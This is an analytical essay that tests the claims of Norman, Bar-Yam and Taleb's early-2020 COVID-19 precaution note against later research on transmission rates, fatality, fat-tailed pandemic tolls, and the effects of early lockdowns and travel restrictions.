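Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb supported their call for early restrictions with factual claims as well as the argument from ruin. They wrote that published estimates of the virus's spread and deadliness were too low, that nearly everything still unknown would tend to make matters worse, and that pandemics are extremely fat-tailed. Researchers have since measured most of these things, and not all of the claims held up. Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb were partly right about how fast the virus spread, but the reason they gave does not fit the evidence.

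### How fast the virus spread

Norman and colleagues wrote that estimates of R0 were "biased downwards". *Reconciling early-outbreak estimates of the basic reproductive number and its uncertainty* (Park, Bolker and colleagues, 2020) compares seven estimates for Wuhan that appeared online between 23 and 26 January. They run from 2.2 to 5.47, with a median of 2.6, if we take the midpoint where a group gave only a range. WHO's preliminary range that week was 1.4 to 2.5.

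Some later work put R0 much higher. The first analyses suggested that infections in Wuhan doubled every six or seven days. In *High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, Sanche, Lin and colleagues (2020) used individual case reports and domestic travel data to revise this to between 2.3 and 3.3 days. That gave an R0 of 5.7 (95% interval 3.8 to 8.9). *Super-spreading events initiated the exponential growth phase of COVID-19* gives similar doubling times, 1.9 to 3.0 days, for China, six European countries and New York State over the two weeks after each had passed 100 cases or ten deaths.

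Other estimates came down. One of the seven January papers first put R0 at 3.8, but its final version, *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)* (Read, Bridgen and colleagues, 2021), put it at 3.11.

In the broadest comparison, *Reliability of Early Estimates of the Basic Reproduction Number of COVID-19*, Dhungel, Rahman and colleagues (2022) pooled 81 studies and estimated R0 at 2.66. That is above WHO's January range, as the note would lead one to expect. But studies published in January averaged 3.87 and those published in August only 2.04, which is the opposite of what an early downward bias would produce. Part of the decline may reflect where the data came from, since the pooled figure was 4.09 for the United States, about 3.4 for Wuhan, Hubei or China as a whole, and 1.91 for India. Individual estimates ranged from 0.4 to 12.58, and Dhungel and colleagues concluded that R0 should not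 be used to assess the risk of an epidemic.

WHO's range for R0 was too low, and the range of 2.6 to 3.8 in the companion paper by Shen, Taleb and Bar-Yam agrees well with later measurements. The early research estimates were scattered but not generally too low. The value of R0 matters because stopping an epidemic requires preventing a fraction 1 − 1/R0 of all infections, which is 29% at an R0 of 1.4, 60% at 2.5, 71% at 3.4 and 82% at 5.7.

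### Why superspreaders did not bias most estimates

Norman and colleagues attributed the supposed bias to superspreaders. Small samples of a very uneven quantity do usually give too low an average, as in the earlier example of ten patients. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) gives a case in which 85% of observations fall below the mean and half fall below 13% of the mean.

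But most modellers in January 2020 were not averaging over a handful of traced patients. They worked from the growth of the total case count, and a patient who infects eighteen people adds eighteen cases to that count. Superspreaders therefore already have their full weight in the curve. To get from the curve to R0, Park and colleagues use the formula

R0 = (1 + κrG)^(1/κ)

Here r is the daily growth rate, G is the average number of days between a person's infection and the infections they cause, and κ measures how much that interval varies. With G at 8 days and κ at 0.5, a doubling time of 6.5 days gives an R0 of 2.0, and a doubling time of 2.8 days gives 4.0. If κ is 0.2, the 2.8-day doubling time gives 5.3. Modellers could therefore reach very different values of R0 even if they agreed about superspreaders.

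Estimates of the growth rate can be too high or too low. *Estimating the Unreported Number of Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Cases in China* found that the share of cases reported rose about 21-fold after 17 January. A modeller who mistook the effect of that rise for the spread of the virus would overestimate R0. The highest of the seven January estimates, 5.47, came from a scenario with no change in reporting.

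Estimates of R0 averaged over detected clusters similarly tend to be too high, because health officials investigate outbreaks that have grown large enough to notice, while chains of infection that died out after one or two people never enter the data. One study estimated R0 at 14.8 on the cruise ship Diamond Princess.

The note's other explanation, that old data come from a less connected world, does not fit the Wuhan revision either. Air travel determines how soon a virus reaches another country, but how fast it doubles inside a city depends mostly on contacts between residents.

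### How uneven the spread was

The premise that a few people cause many of the infections was correct. Adam, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Clustering and superspreading potential of SARS-CoV-2 infections in Hong Kong*, analysed contact tracing for 1,038 cases and estimated that 19% of them led to 80% of local transmission.

It is harder to say whether the distribution has a fat tail in the strict sense, which requires a power law. Under a power law, the chance that one patient infects more than x people falls in proportion to 1/x^α. If α is 1.5, doubling x cuts the chance to about a third, however large x already is. When α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite and sample averages settle down very slowly. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too, and sample averages don't settle down at all.

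Wong and Collins (2020), in *Evidence that coronavirus superspreading is fat-tailed*, collected 60 events in which one person infected more than six others. The largest, in a Hong Kong apartment building, involved 187 infections. They estimated that α was between 1 and 2, which would support the note. But only 45 of the events involved the new virus, and the other 15 involved SARS.

Daouia, Stupfler and Usseglio-Carleve (2023), in *Extreme value modelling of SARS-CoV-2 community transmission using discrete Generalised Pareto distributions*, objected to combining data on SARS and the new virus. The two largest events in the combined data were SARS outbreaks, and statistical tests suggested that the two viruses followed different distributions. For the new virus alone, they estimated α at about 4. They obtained nearly the same value from a far larger source, contact tracing for 88,527 patients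 in two Indian states, in which 71% of patients had no traced infections and the highest number traced to one patient was 39. In South Korean data from the first half of 2020, they could not rule out a thin tail.

An α of 4 makes the average fairly easy to measure. In the Indian data, the average over a random sample of 1,000 patients would typically be off by only about 7%. However, that average is 0.48 infections per patient, and an epidemic with an average that low would die out, so the tracers must have missed many infections, perhaps including some of the largest events. Incomplete tracing biases estimates of R0 downwards, but it would do so even if everyone infected the same number of people.

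Fat tails are easier to find when researchers count whole outbreaks. Daouia and colleagues found them in the cluster sizes of 13 of 15 countries and American states. Their data included a cluster of 1,761 people in a Colorado prison. In *COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States follow Taylor's law* (2022), Cohen, Davis and Samorodnitsky found that cases and deaths varied between counties as expected from distributions with infinite variance.

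Uneven spread can also make an epidemic easier to control. Wong and Collins simulated an outbreak in a network of 1,000 people where a few had very many contacts. Isolating everyone with more than ten contacts, about a fifth of the population, brought R0 below 1. In a network with the same average but more equal numbers of contacts, the same rule isolated about half the population and did not bring R0 below 1. This supports measures against large gatherings more directly than it supports a general limit on movement.

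### How deadly the virus was

Norman and colleagues wrote that mortality rates were "downward biased" because deaths lag behind cases. Suppose a city has 1,000 confirmed cases and 30 deaths, a case fatality rate of 3%. If cases double every six days and patients who die do so 12 days after testing positive, the 30 deaths all come from the 250 people who had tested positive by 12 days earlier. Their fatality rate is 12%, four times the rate calculated from all 1,000 cases. Undetected infections cause the opposite error, making the rate look too high.

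Now suppose that tests find only one infection in 20. The 250 cases then represent 5,000 infections, and 30 deaths among 5,000 infected people is 0.6%. The delay made the published rate four times too low and the missed infections made it 20 times too high, so the published rate was five times an infected person's risk of dying. The two errors would have cancelled out if tests had found one infection in four.

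Read and colleagues estimated that officials in Wuhan detected 5% of infections, or one in 20, and that about 21,000 people there had caught the virus between 1 and 22 January. Other models differed widely. *A Systematic Review of COVID-19 Epidemiology Based on Current Evidence* lists estimates from 12,400 infections in the city by 22 January to 75,815 by 25 January. If even the lowest of these estimates was about right, the undetected infections had a larger effect than the delay.

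The later death toll also points to a fatality rate below 3%. If the virus had killed 3% of the people it infected and half the world had caught it, about 117 million people would have died. WHO estimates 22.1 million excess deaths through 2023. Vaccines account for some of the difference, but not for most of it in 2020, when hardly anyone had been vaccinated.

The risk of dying from an infection rose steeply with age, so no single fatality rate describes everyone. Infected children very rarely died, while roughly one in ten unvaccinated people in their late eighties did. NECSI favoured an infection fatality rate of 2.0%, a figure in the title of a Diamond Princess analysis on its publication list, which also includes the note by Norman and colleagues. A ship is a good place to measure the rate, since testing everyone on board removes most of the error from missed infections. But cruise passengers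 are much older than the general population, so 2.0% on the ship is compatible with well under 1% in a typical country.

The claim about mortality was therefore right about the delay but wrong about the direction of the overall error. The published rates of 3% to 4% were too low for confirmed cases but too high for everyone infected. Pandemic planners need the rate for everyone infected, because multiplying it by expected infections gives expected deaths.

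### Transmission without symptoms

The note's one example of an unknown that could defeat public policy was whether people without symptoms could pass on the virus. They could, and *Recent Understandings Toward Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)*, a review from the first year of the pandemic, lists both patients who never develop symptoms and those still incubating the disease among the main sources of infection.

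The timing of cases supports this. The serial interval is the time between when one patient's symptoms start and when symptoms start in someone that patient infects. Dhungel and colleagues cite a finding that it fell from 7.8 days to 2.6 between January and February 2020, probably because patients were isolating sooner. Sanche and colleagues put the incubation period at 4.2 days. Combined with the 2.6-day interval, that would mean the second person was infected, on average, 1.6 days before the first felt ill. Isolating patients once they had symptoms would be too late to prevent those infections, and temperature checks would miss the people passing on the virus.

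This was the note's clearest success, and it also supports the doubts about isolation and contact tracing. The ECDC identified the same unknown on the same day.

### Whether the variants became deadlier

Norman and colleagues also warned of "the selective dominance of increasingly worse pathogens". The virus then mutated for years in a highly connected world, which is a partial test of this idea. New variants repeatedly displaced older ones by spreading faster. Du, Hong and colleagues (2022) report the most striking case in *Reproduction Number of the Omicron Variant Triples That of the Delta Variant*. Some of Omicron's advantage came from its ability to infect people who were immune to earlier strains.

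Delta, the dominant variant for much of 2021, caused more severe illness than the original strain. Omicron, which replaced Delta and spread more successfully than any earlier variant, caused less severe illness than Delta. Vaccines and earlier infections protected many people by then, so the decline in deaths after 2021 is poor evidence of how deadly the virus itself was.

The extinction model behind the warning did not predict that the virus would become deadlier, because in that model a "worse" pathogen is a more contagious one. The coronavirus usually spread to other people days or weeks before it killed anyone, so being deadlier did little to help or hinder a strain's spread. Selection therefore favoured contagiousness, while severity changed largely by chance. This was still dangerous, since the next variant could have been more severe.

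### Convexity and the other unknowns

The note's broadest claim about uncertainty is that "practically all" of it tends to make the problem potentially worse, because epidemics are convex to uncertainty. Simple arithmetic shows this for the early stage of an epidemic. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* lists 11 studies with average doubling times from 2.3 to 7.4 days. Suppose a city has 100 infections and an official considers the two ends of that range equally likely. After 30 days, slow growth leads to about 1,700 infections and fast growth to about 844,000, so the expected number is about 423,000. If the official instead assumes a growth rate halfway between the two, the forecast is about 37,000, which is too low by a factor of 11.

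Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo show that the same mechanism can create fat tails. Say an outbreak starts with one case and reaches X = e^r cases after a fixed period, where r is the total growth. If r follows an exponential distribution with parameter λ, which is not fat-tailed, then

P(X > x) = P(r > ln x) = e^(−λ ln x) = x^(−λ)

This is a power law. With λ at 0.5, the chance of more than 100 cases is 10%, of more than 10,000 is 1%, and of more than a million is 0.1%. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, which the note cites on R0, Taleb (2020) calls it a paradox that the death toll is so erratic when the growth rate is not. But the fact that the growth rate is not erratic also weakens the note's claim about R0, because most modellers had measured that rate.

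Convexity holds in the first weeks of an epidemic, the period to which Norman and colleagues applied the idea, but it does not last for the whole epidemic. If the city has ten million people and growth slows as fewer remain to infect, after 120 days the slow epidemic will have infected about 4.3 million people and the fast one nearly everybody, for an average of about 7.2 million. An epidemic growing at the halfway rate would also have infected nearly everybody by then, so uncertainty about growth now lowers the expected number of infections.

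Convexity also does not mean that most unknowns will turn out badly, and in this pandemic most did not. The table compares how the main unknowns turned out with what officials assumed or feared in January 2020.

| Unknown in January 2020 | What happened | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of spread | R0 above WHO's range | Worse |
| Transmission without symptoms | Common | Worse |
| Contagiousness of later variants | Rose repeatedly | Worse |
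| Risk of death per infection | Well below the published 3% to 4% | Better |
| Superspreading | Less extreme than with SARS | Better |
| Vaccines | In use within a year | Better |
| Severity of later variants | Rose with Delta, fell with Omicron | Mixed |

The three-to-three tally depends on how the unknowns are divided, and it understates the bad news because the effects of the unknowns about growth compound. Cutting the fatality rate to one-fifth cuts deaths to one-fifth, but if infections double every three days instead of every six, there are 32 times as many after a month. The worst of the growth unknowns also became clear first, while the vaccines arrived after the virus had reached nearly every country.

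### How fat the tail of pandemic deaths is

The note opens with the premise that pandemics are extremely fat-tailed but gives no data on past pandemics. Within three months, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) supplied some in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*. They compiled death tolls for 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, which had then killed about 133,500. The median toll is 76,000 and the mean is 4.9 million. The Black Death, at 137.5 million deaths, accounts for nearly 40% of the total.

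A power law fitted directly to such data can imply an infinite average, which is impossible, because no disease can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb solve this by stretching the scale. They replace each toll y with

z = L − H ln((H − y)/(H − L))

where L is the smallest toll they count and H is the world population, 7.7 billion. As y approaches H, z goes to infinity, but ordinary tolls hardly change. The Black Death moves only from 137.5 to 138.7 million. They fit a distribution to the stretched values above 200,000, which leaves 25 epidemics, and then convert the result back.

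The fit gives an α of about 0.62, so a toll ten times larger is only about four times less likely. The average toll of an epidemic above the threshold is 20.1 million under the fit, compared with 13.9 million in the raw data. The raw average is probably too low here, for the same reason that Norman and colleagues wrongly applied to R0.

Cirillo and Taleb conclude that pandemics pose a potentially existential risk. With their fitted values, their formula implies that about one in 90 epidemics above the threshold would kill more than a billion people, and about one in 500 more than seven billion. These are extrapolations from 25 events, the largest of which killed 35% of the people then alive. The standard error is also large, with a 95% interval for α of about 0.4 to 1.7, and Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that more data could make the estimated average finite.

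Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same 72 tolls and found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve, fits them just as well. Its tail looks like a power law over a long stretch but eventually falls faster. A power law was adequate for the 21 largest epidemics, but the log-normal fitted significantly better when Corral included smaller ones. The estimate of α also rose with the threshold, from 0.34 at 33,000 deaths to 0.45 at 360,000 and above 1 for the very largest events. A true power law would give a roughly stable value, and artificial log-normal data showed the same drift.

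Corral also criticised the list of epidemics as incomplete. It contains only the Black Death between 735 and 1485, but about one epidemic every two years after 2000. A single history of Spain mentions ten epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths that are missing from the list. Cirillo and Taleb had checked their result by randomly deleting up to seven epidemics, but as Corral points out, deleting known events cannot correct for a record that is missing mostly small ones.

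Corral does not find the log-normal alternative reassuring. As an exercise, he calculated the expected final toll of a pandemic that has already killed a million people. The average of the 18 historical cases is 21 million, the log-normal gives 109 million, and a power law with α below 1 gives infinity. WHO's later figure of 22.1 million for COVID-19 happens to be close to the historical average. Corral disputes the exact shape of the tail, but under either shape a planner who prepares for the typical epidemic will be badly unprepared for the worst ones.

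Newer data come closer to the original claim. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled data on 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, with death tolls and durations for 182 of them. They measured intensity as deaths per year as a share of the world population and found a power-law tail with an α of 0.71. If new epidemics arise at the rate of the two decades before COVID-19, they expect an event as intense as the 1918 influenza about once in 400 years, and one as intense as COVID-19 about once in 59 years. Some modelling suggests that COVID-19 deaths in certain countries would have been up to eight times higher without countermeasures. An event eight times as intense as COVID-19 would occur about once in 209 years, which gives a person who lives to 100 a 38% chance of seeing one.

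These results do not support the note's claim that "the tail is becoming fatter as connectivity increases". Marani and colleagues found that one distribution of intensity fitted the whole period from 1600 to 1945, although steamships and railways transformed travel during it. The rate at which epidemics began changed by a factor of nine, and they estimate that the yearly risk of a 1918-sized event is lower today than it was in 1918. Their record stops before mass air travel, because they left out epidemics that vaccines or modern treatments may have ended, so they could have missed a recent change in the tail. They do expect the danger to grow, but because of environmental change rather than connectivity. If environmental change triples the rate at which new diseases pass from animals to people, the interval between events like the 1918 influenza would shrink from 400 years to 127.

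## What acting earlier and cutting travel achieved

Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb wanted governments to act before researchers had measured the virus, because an epidemic keeps growing while officials wait for data. One short formula gives the benefit of controlling an outbreak sooner, and another gives the benefit of keeping infected travellers out.

### The arithmetic of growth

Suppose infections double every d days. If a government acts t days earlier, the number of infections at the moment it acts is smaller by a factor of

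2^(t/d)

With a doubling time of three days, acting a week earlier means five times fewer infections, and acting two weeks earlier means 25 times fewer. With a doubling time of six days, the factors are only 2.2 and 5. If the measures make the epidemic shrink, later infections and deaths fall by about the same factor, since they all descend from the infections present when the measures began.

The formula assumes that growth is steady until the measures begin and that they work equally well whenever they begin. It breaks down when there are few infections. England's first lockdown began on 23 March 2020, 57 days after the note. At three days per doubling, that is 19 doublings, or a factor of about 500,000, more than the number of infections England can have had to begin with. In late January a country outside China had hardly any infections to suppress, but its government could influence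 how many infected people arrived.

The second formula covers that case. If a country cuts infected arrivals by a fraction f, the epidemic they seed is smaller in the same proportion on any given day, and it catches up after

log2(1/(1 − f))

doublings. The table converts this into days.

| Cut in infected arrivals | Doublings gained | Delay if cases double every 3 days | Delay if cases double every 6 days |
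|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 3 days | 6 days |
| 80% | 2.3 | 7 days | 14 days |
| 90% | 3.3 | 10 days | 20 days |
| 99% | 6.6 | 20 days | 40 days |

These delays apply only if the virus is not yet spreading inside the country. If half of all future infections would trace back to people already infected there, a perfect travel ban would prevent only the other half and delay the epidemic by one doubling time.

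The formula also treats infections as a smooth quantity, which is misleading when there are only a few, because many infected people pass the virus to nobody. If each infected arrival has a 20% chance of starting a lasting outbreak, 100 arrivals make an outbreak practically certain. A 90% cut leaves ten arrivals and an 89% chance of an outbreak, while a 99% cut leaves one arrival and a 20% chance. Going from a 90% cut to a 99% cut therefore lowers the chance far more than the first 90% does. But if one infected person still gets through every week, the chance of an outbreak is back at 89% after ten weeks. Norman and colleagues apply the same arithmetic of repeated exposure to human extinction.

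Delaying an epidemic saves lives only if people use the extra time, for instance to build up testing, learn how to treat patients or prepare measures that stop the epidemic from growing. In the simplest epidemic model, where everyone mixes evenly and nobody changes their behaviour, the share of people eventually infected depends on R0 and not on the starting date. With an R0 of 2.5, that share is about 89%.

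Waiting can also be useful, because officials may choose better once they know more about a disease. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* mentions research on holding a measure in reserve for that reason. It adds that when an epidemic grows as fast as COVID-19 did, officials have effectively no time to learn before their first decision, so such strategies become relevant only once strong measures have suppressed transmission.

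### Models of earlier action

Researchers estimate how the timing of restrictions affected an epidemic by fitting a model to what happened, then running it again with a different start date for the restrictions.

The best-known estimate for China is by Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues (2020). They used mobile phone data to track movement within and between 340 cities, and simulated the spread with a model that sorts people into susceptible, exposed, infected and removed. They tested bans on travel between cities, early detection and isolation of cases, and limits on contact within cities. A week's delay in all three would have tripled infections, according to the Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium's *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, a Johns Hopkins University review of the study. With no measures at all, cases would have been 67 times higher by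 the end of February, a figure cited in *China's Fight Against COVID-19*.

Detection and isolation had the largest effect of the three, and limits on contact had nearly as large an effect. The travel bans had the smallest because the virus had already spread beyond Hubei when they began. The Compendium points out two weaknesses in the study by Lai and colleagues. They assume that a detected patient infects nobody else, which overstates the effect of isolation, and their case numbers imply that China detected more than half of its infections, which is probably too high a share.

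Other models give similar results for shorter shifts. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review, reports that Yang and colleagues projected 40,991 cases in China by the end of April if the measures had come five days earlier, and 351,874 if they had come five days later. *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19 reveals the effectiveness* puts Germany's early spreading rate at 0.41 per day and its recovery rate at 0.12. The difference, 0.29, means that cases doubled about every 2.4 days and so grew about fourfold in five days.

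In *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) modelled infections county by county, with commuters carrying the virus between counties. They estimated how transmission fell in each place after 15 March, then simulated the same declines starting earlier. In the preliminary figures they released that May, starting one week earlier would have prevented 54% of the deaths reported by 3 May, or about 35,000, and starting two weeks earlier would have prevented 89%. In the New York area, starting one week earlier would have prevented 86%.

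Two models of England give different estimates of the effect. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* puts deaths up to 1 July at 48,600. A lockdown one week earlier would have reduced them to 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400), and one a week later would have raised them to 132,800. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* gives a larger benefit, with 74% fewer confirmed cases and about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June if both voluntary distancing and lockdown had started a week earlier.

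Under the first formula, the doubling time implied by each factor is the number of days moved divided by the factor's base-2 logarithm.

| Place and outcome | Change in timing | Factor | Doubling time implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, infections (Lai) | 7 days later | 3.0 times more | 4.4 days |
| China, cases (Yang) | 5 days later instead of 5 days earlier | 8.6 times more | 3.2 days |
| United States, deaths | 7 days earlier | 2.2 times fewer | 6.2 days |
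| United States, deaths | 14 days earlier | 9.3 times fewer | 4.3 days |
| New York area, deaths | 7 days earlier | 6.9 times fewer | 2.5 days |
| England, deaths to 1 July | 7 days earlier | 1.9 times fewer | 7.6 days |
| England, deaths to 1 July | 7 days later | 2.7 times more | 4.8 days |
| England, cases to 1 June | 7 days earlier | 3.8 times fewer | 3.6 days |

The longer doubling times have ordinary explanations. When a model stops counting on a fixed date, the epidemic controlled earlier has an extra week to add deaths, which narrows the gap. Growth may also have slowed before the restrictions as people became more careful. Otherwise the results are close to what the formula gives for any fast epidemic. The models treat geography and reporting more realistically than the formula does. But their results depend mostly on the measured growth rate and on the assumption that the same measures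 would have worked just as well earlier, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Earlier action would also have shortened the restrictions. In the second English model, starting a week earlier cuts the time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. Cases had risen quickly but fell slowly, so a week of growth took about five weeks to undo. *Effects of Proactive Social Distancing on COVID-19 Outbreaks in 58 Cities, China* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in data from real cities, where each day's delay in distancing postponed containment by 2.4 days (95% interval 1.0 to 3.9). In general, if cases double every d days before the measures and halve every h days under them, each day of delay adds h/d days of restrictions.

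One drawback of acting earlier is that it leaves more people without immunity. In the first English model, an earlier lockdown could lead to a larger second wave unless the government also brought its autumn measures forward. Pei and colleagues found that an epidemic which had seemed under control for almost two weeks after reopening would surge again, and that each further week of delay would add about 32,000 American deaths by 1 July.

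### Whether people would have changed their behaviour anyway

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry into the country's response, adopted one of these estimates as an official finding. Its 2025 report on political decisions concluded that the lockdown of 23 March should have come a week earlier. The *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* states that this would have meant approximately 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July, which is the difference between 48,600 and 25,600 in the first English model. Given the interval around that model's lower figure, the reduction could be anywhere from about 10,000 to about 33,000.

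The executive summary of the report claimed that modelling "has established" the reduction. After a reader complained to the Office for Statistics Regulation, which regulates British official statistics, it raised the matter with the Inquiry in February 2026 in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. Trust the Evidence's *The Covid Inquiry’s Modelling Problem*, a blog post by critics of the Inquiry, reports that the regulator objected that the summary was more certain than the body of the report, and that the scenario behind the number assumed that people changed their behaviour voluntarily sooner, as well as an earlier legal order. According to the same post, the Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted that "established" was too strong. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, he also noted that the regulator was not questioning the conclusion about timing.

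Britons had begun to keep their distance before the lockdown order of 23 March, partly because the government had advised it from the 16th and partly because they could see what was happening in Italy. If people would have cut their contacts anyway, a model that attributes the whole fall in transmission to the order exaggerates its effect. A model that moves both the order and the voluntary distancing a week earlier estimates what would have happened if the whole country had also become alarmed a week sooner, which no government can bring about by order.

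Evidence from elsewhere shows that the effect of an order depends on what people are already doing. *Estimating time-dependent contact*, a model of the island of Ireland, finds that starting lockdowns one or two weeks earlier would have reduced hospital admissions in most cases. But shifting the second lockdown by a week had no clear effect in Northern Ireland or the Republic, and people there were already reducing their contacts before it began. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* finds that the date of an order shifted the peak of cases and deaths by only about a day on average, although the effect was stronger in regions that acted late. This result does not contradict the models, because the date of a peak is a poor measure of how many people die, but it does show how much regions differed.

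The objection is also weaker against very early action. In late January hardly anyone outside China had changed their habits, so an order would have had more behaviour left to change than it did in March. But people who have seen no deaths may not comply. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that compliance may lag when people do not appreciate the risk, but their model leaves this out. The American and European estimates are for restrictions moved by two weeks or less, within a period when the danger was already visible. None of them covers a restriction imposed in the week the note appeared.

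The Inquiry's other finding on timing is closer to the note's advice. The Inquiry held that the mandatory lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if restrictions such as self-isolation and household quarantine had come before 16 March, when there were fewer cases. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports this as prominently as the 23,000 deaths. The finding is a judgement, not a modelled estimate, but it follows from the formula because a smaller epidemic takes less time to bring down.

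### What travel limits achieved

China closed Wuhan's transport links on 23 January. Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues simulated the effect in *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak* (2020), using a global model that links populations through airline and commuting data. They estimated that the closure delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only three to five days, because infected travellers had already reached many cities. If cases double every four days, a country would gain about the same delay by halving its infected arrivals.

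The closure did more for other countries. Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that it reduced the number of cases China exported by nearly 80% until mid-February. *Impact of international travel and border control measures on the global spread of the novel 2019 coronavirus outbreak* (Wells, Sah and colleagues, 2020) similarly estimated an average reduction of 81% in daily exports over the first three and a half weeks. By the delay formula, an 80% cut delays spread by one week if cases double every three days and by two weeks if they double every six. Wells and colleagues also estimated that most infected travellers were still incubating the disease when they arrived, which agrees with ECDC's January estimate.

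Chinazzi and colleagues then modelled further limits on international travel. They found that cutting travel to and from mainland China by 90% would have only a modest effect on the epidemic's course unless transmission within communities also fell by at least half. This is the main qualification to the note's demand for restricted mobility. If people go on infecting others at the same rate once the virus has entered, closing the border does little more than delay the epidemic. With R0 at 2.5, halving transmission lowers the reproduction number to 1.25, and an epidemic growing that slowly is much more sensitive to how many infected people arrive.

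*Effect of internationally imported cases on internal spread of COVID-19* (Russell, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared the expected number of infected travellers with the number of infections inside each country. In May 2020, with travel at its 2019 level, imported cases would have made up more than 10% of new infections in 102 of 136 countries. By September they would have made up no more than 10% in 106 of 162. Closing the border to ten infected arrivals a day helps a country a great deal if it has five local infections a day, but hardly at all if it has 1,000. On 26 January, infected arrivals outnumbered local infections in almost every country outside China, and nearly all confirmed foreign cases were people who had travelled from Wuhan. The note was therefore well timed, whatever the quality of its argument.

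The broadest review of the evidence is more cautious. In *International travel-related control measures to contain the COVID-19 pandemic*, Burns, Movsisyan and colleagues (2021) reviewed 62 studies, 49 of them modelling studies, for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Most of the studies of limits on cross-border travel predicted a benefit, but the predicted delay ranged from less than one day to 85 days. Burns and colleagues rated the evidence that such limits reduce cases or slow the spread as very low certainty, the lowest of Cochrane's four grades. This rating means that the true effect may be very different from the estimates, not that it is small.

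Later reviews have not resolved the matter, because governments seldom tried one measure at a time. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission*, published in 2024, found 22 suitable studies from China, 15 of which examined packages of measures. China combined enforced stay-at-home orders with mass testing, contact tracing, masks and screening of arrivals, and reported 4,791 deaths in 2020, or 3.2 per million people. The package worked that year, but the record does not show how much each measure contributed.

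*SARS-Cov-2 trajectory predictions and scenario simulations from a global perspective* finds that an early, complete ban on international travel helps most Western countries but raises cases in the United States and Switzerland. In the model, more infected people leave those two countries than enter them, so a ban keeps infections at home. The result depends on the model's estimates of who was travelling, and exporting those infections would not have helped the world as a whole. Lewis (2016), in *Halting Global Pandemics via the Commercial Air Route Network*, mentions a similar, older theory that long flights break an outbreak into small clusters, which health officials can contain one by one. He calls the theory provocative and says it needs testing.

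Lewis proposed targeted limits on air travel. In a network of the 1,000 best-connected airports, he identified 84 whose isolation would break the network into separate islands. This would be far cheaper than stopping every flight, but the contagion could still spread within an island, and the model leaves out roads, railways and ships.

### The American and Italian bans

Two partial bans at the end of January show how travellers and the virus get past such limits. On 31 January President Trump signed a proclamation barring most foreign nationals who had been in mainland China in the previous 14 days from entering the United States from 2 February. It exempted American citizens, permanent residents and many of their relatives, who could be infected like any other traveller. *430,000 People Have Traveled From China to U.S. Since Coronavirus Surfaced* (2020), a New York Times investigation,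 counted that many arrivals on direct flights from the beginning of January to early April, including nearly 40,000 in the two months after the ban.

Those numbers imply that daily arrivals fell by about 95%, partly because airlines cancelled flights. By the delay formula, that would have delayed the outbreak by 13 days at a doubling time of three days, if China were the only source and the virus were not already spreading in the United States. Neither condition held. The country still admitted travellers from Europe, with few restrictions, until 13 March. *Introductions and early spread of SARS-CoV-2 in the New York City area* (Gonzalez-Reiche, Hernandez and colleagues, 2020) compared virus genomes from patients in New York and traced the city's early outbreak mainly to Europe and other parts of the United States.

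Italy suspended direct flights from China on 31 January, after two Chinese tourists fell ill in Rome. Travellers from China could still fly to another European country and continue to Italy without a border check, which made them harder for health officials to identify. Three weeks later, doctors in the northern town of Codogno found an infected patient with no direct link to China, and within days northern Italy had the largest known outbreak in Europe.

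Investigators later found that the virus had been spreading in Lombardy for weeks before the outbreak in Codogno was detected. Some of the infections that led to the outbreak may therefore have entered Italy before the ban, and others may have come in on indirect flights after it. Nobody has shown which mattered more. In either case, a ban on flights from one country, with no quarantine for people arriving by other routes and little testing at home, could not have stopped the virus.

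People get around closures inside a country too. Early in 2020, Evidence Aid's *How worried should we be about the Novel Coronavirus?* predicted that if planes, trains and buses stopped, "people will escape through back roads". It also warned that quarantine gives infected people a reason to hide their symptoms, but still called it essential in every epidemic.

These failures are only weak evidence against the note, since Norman and colleagues asked for something broader than a ban on flights from one country. But the note gave so little detail that a government could have read it on 26 January, done what the United States or Italy did, and reasonably claimed to be following it. The few countries that kept the virus out for long periods closed their borders to nearly everyone and quarantined those they let in.

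### Is reducing connectivity the only robust approach?

Norman and colleagues wrote that temporarily reducing connectivity "is the only approach that is robust against misestimations" of a pathogen's properties. This is partly right. Keeping people apart slows any infection that passes between them, however deadly or contagious it turns out to be and whether or not its carriers have symptoms. By contrast, a vaccine has to match the virus, a temperature check works only if infected people have a fever, and a test works only after someone has designed it.

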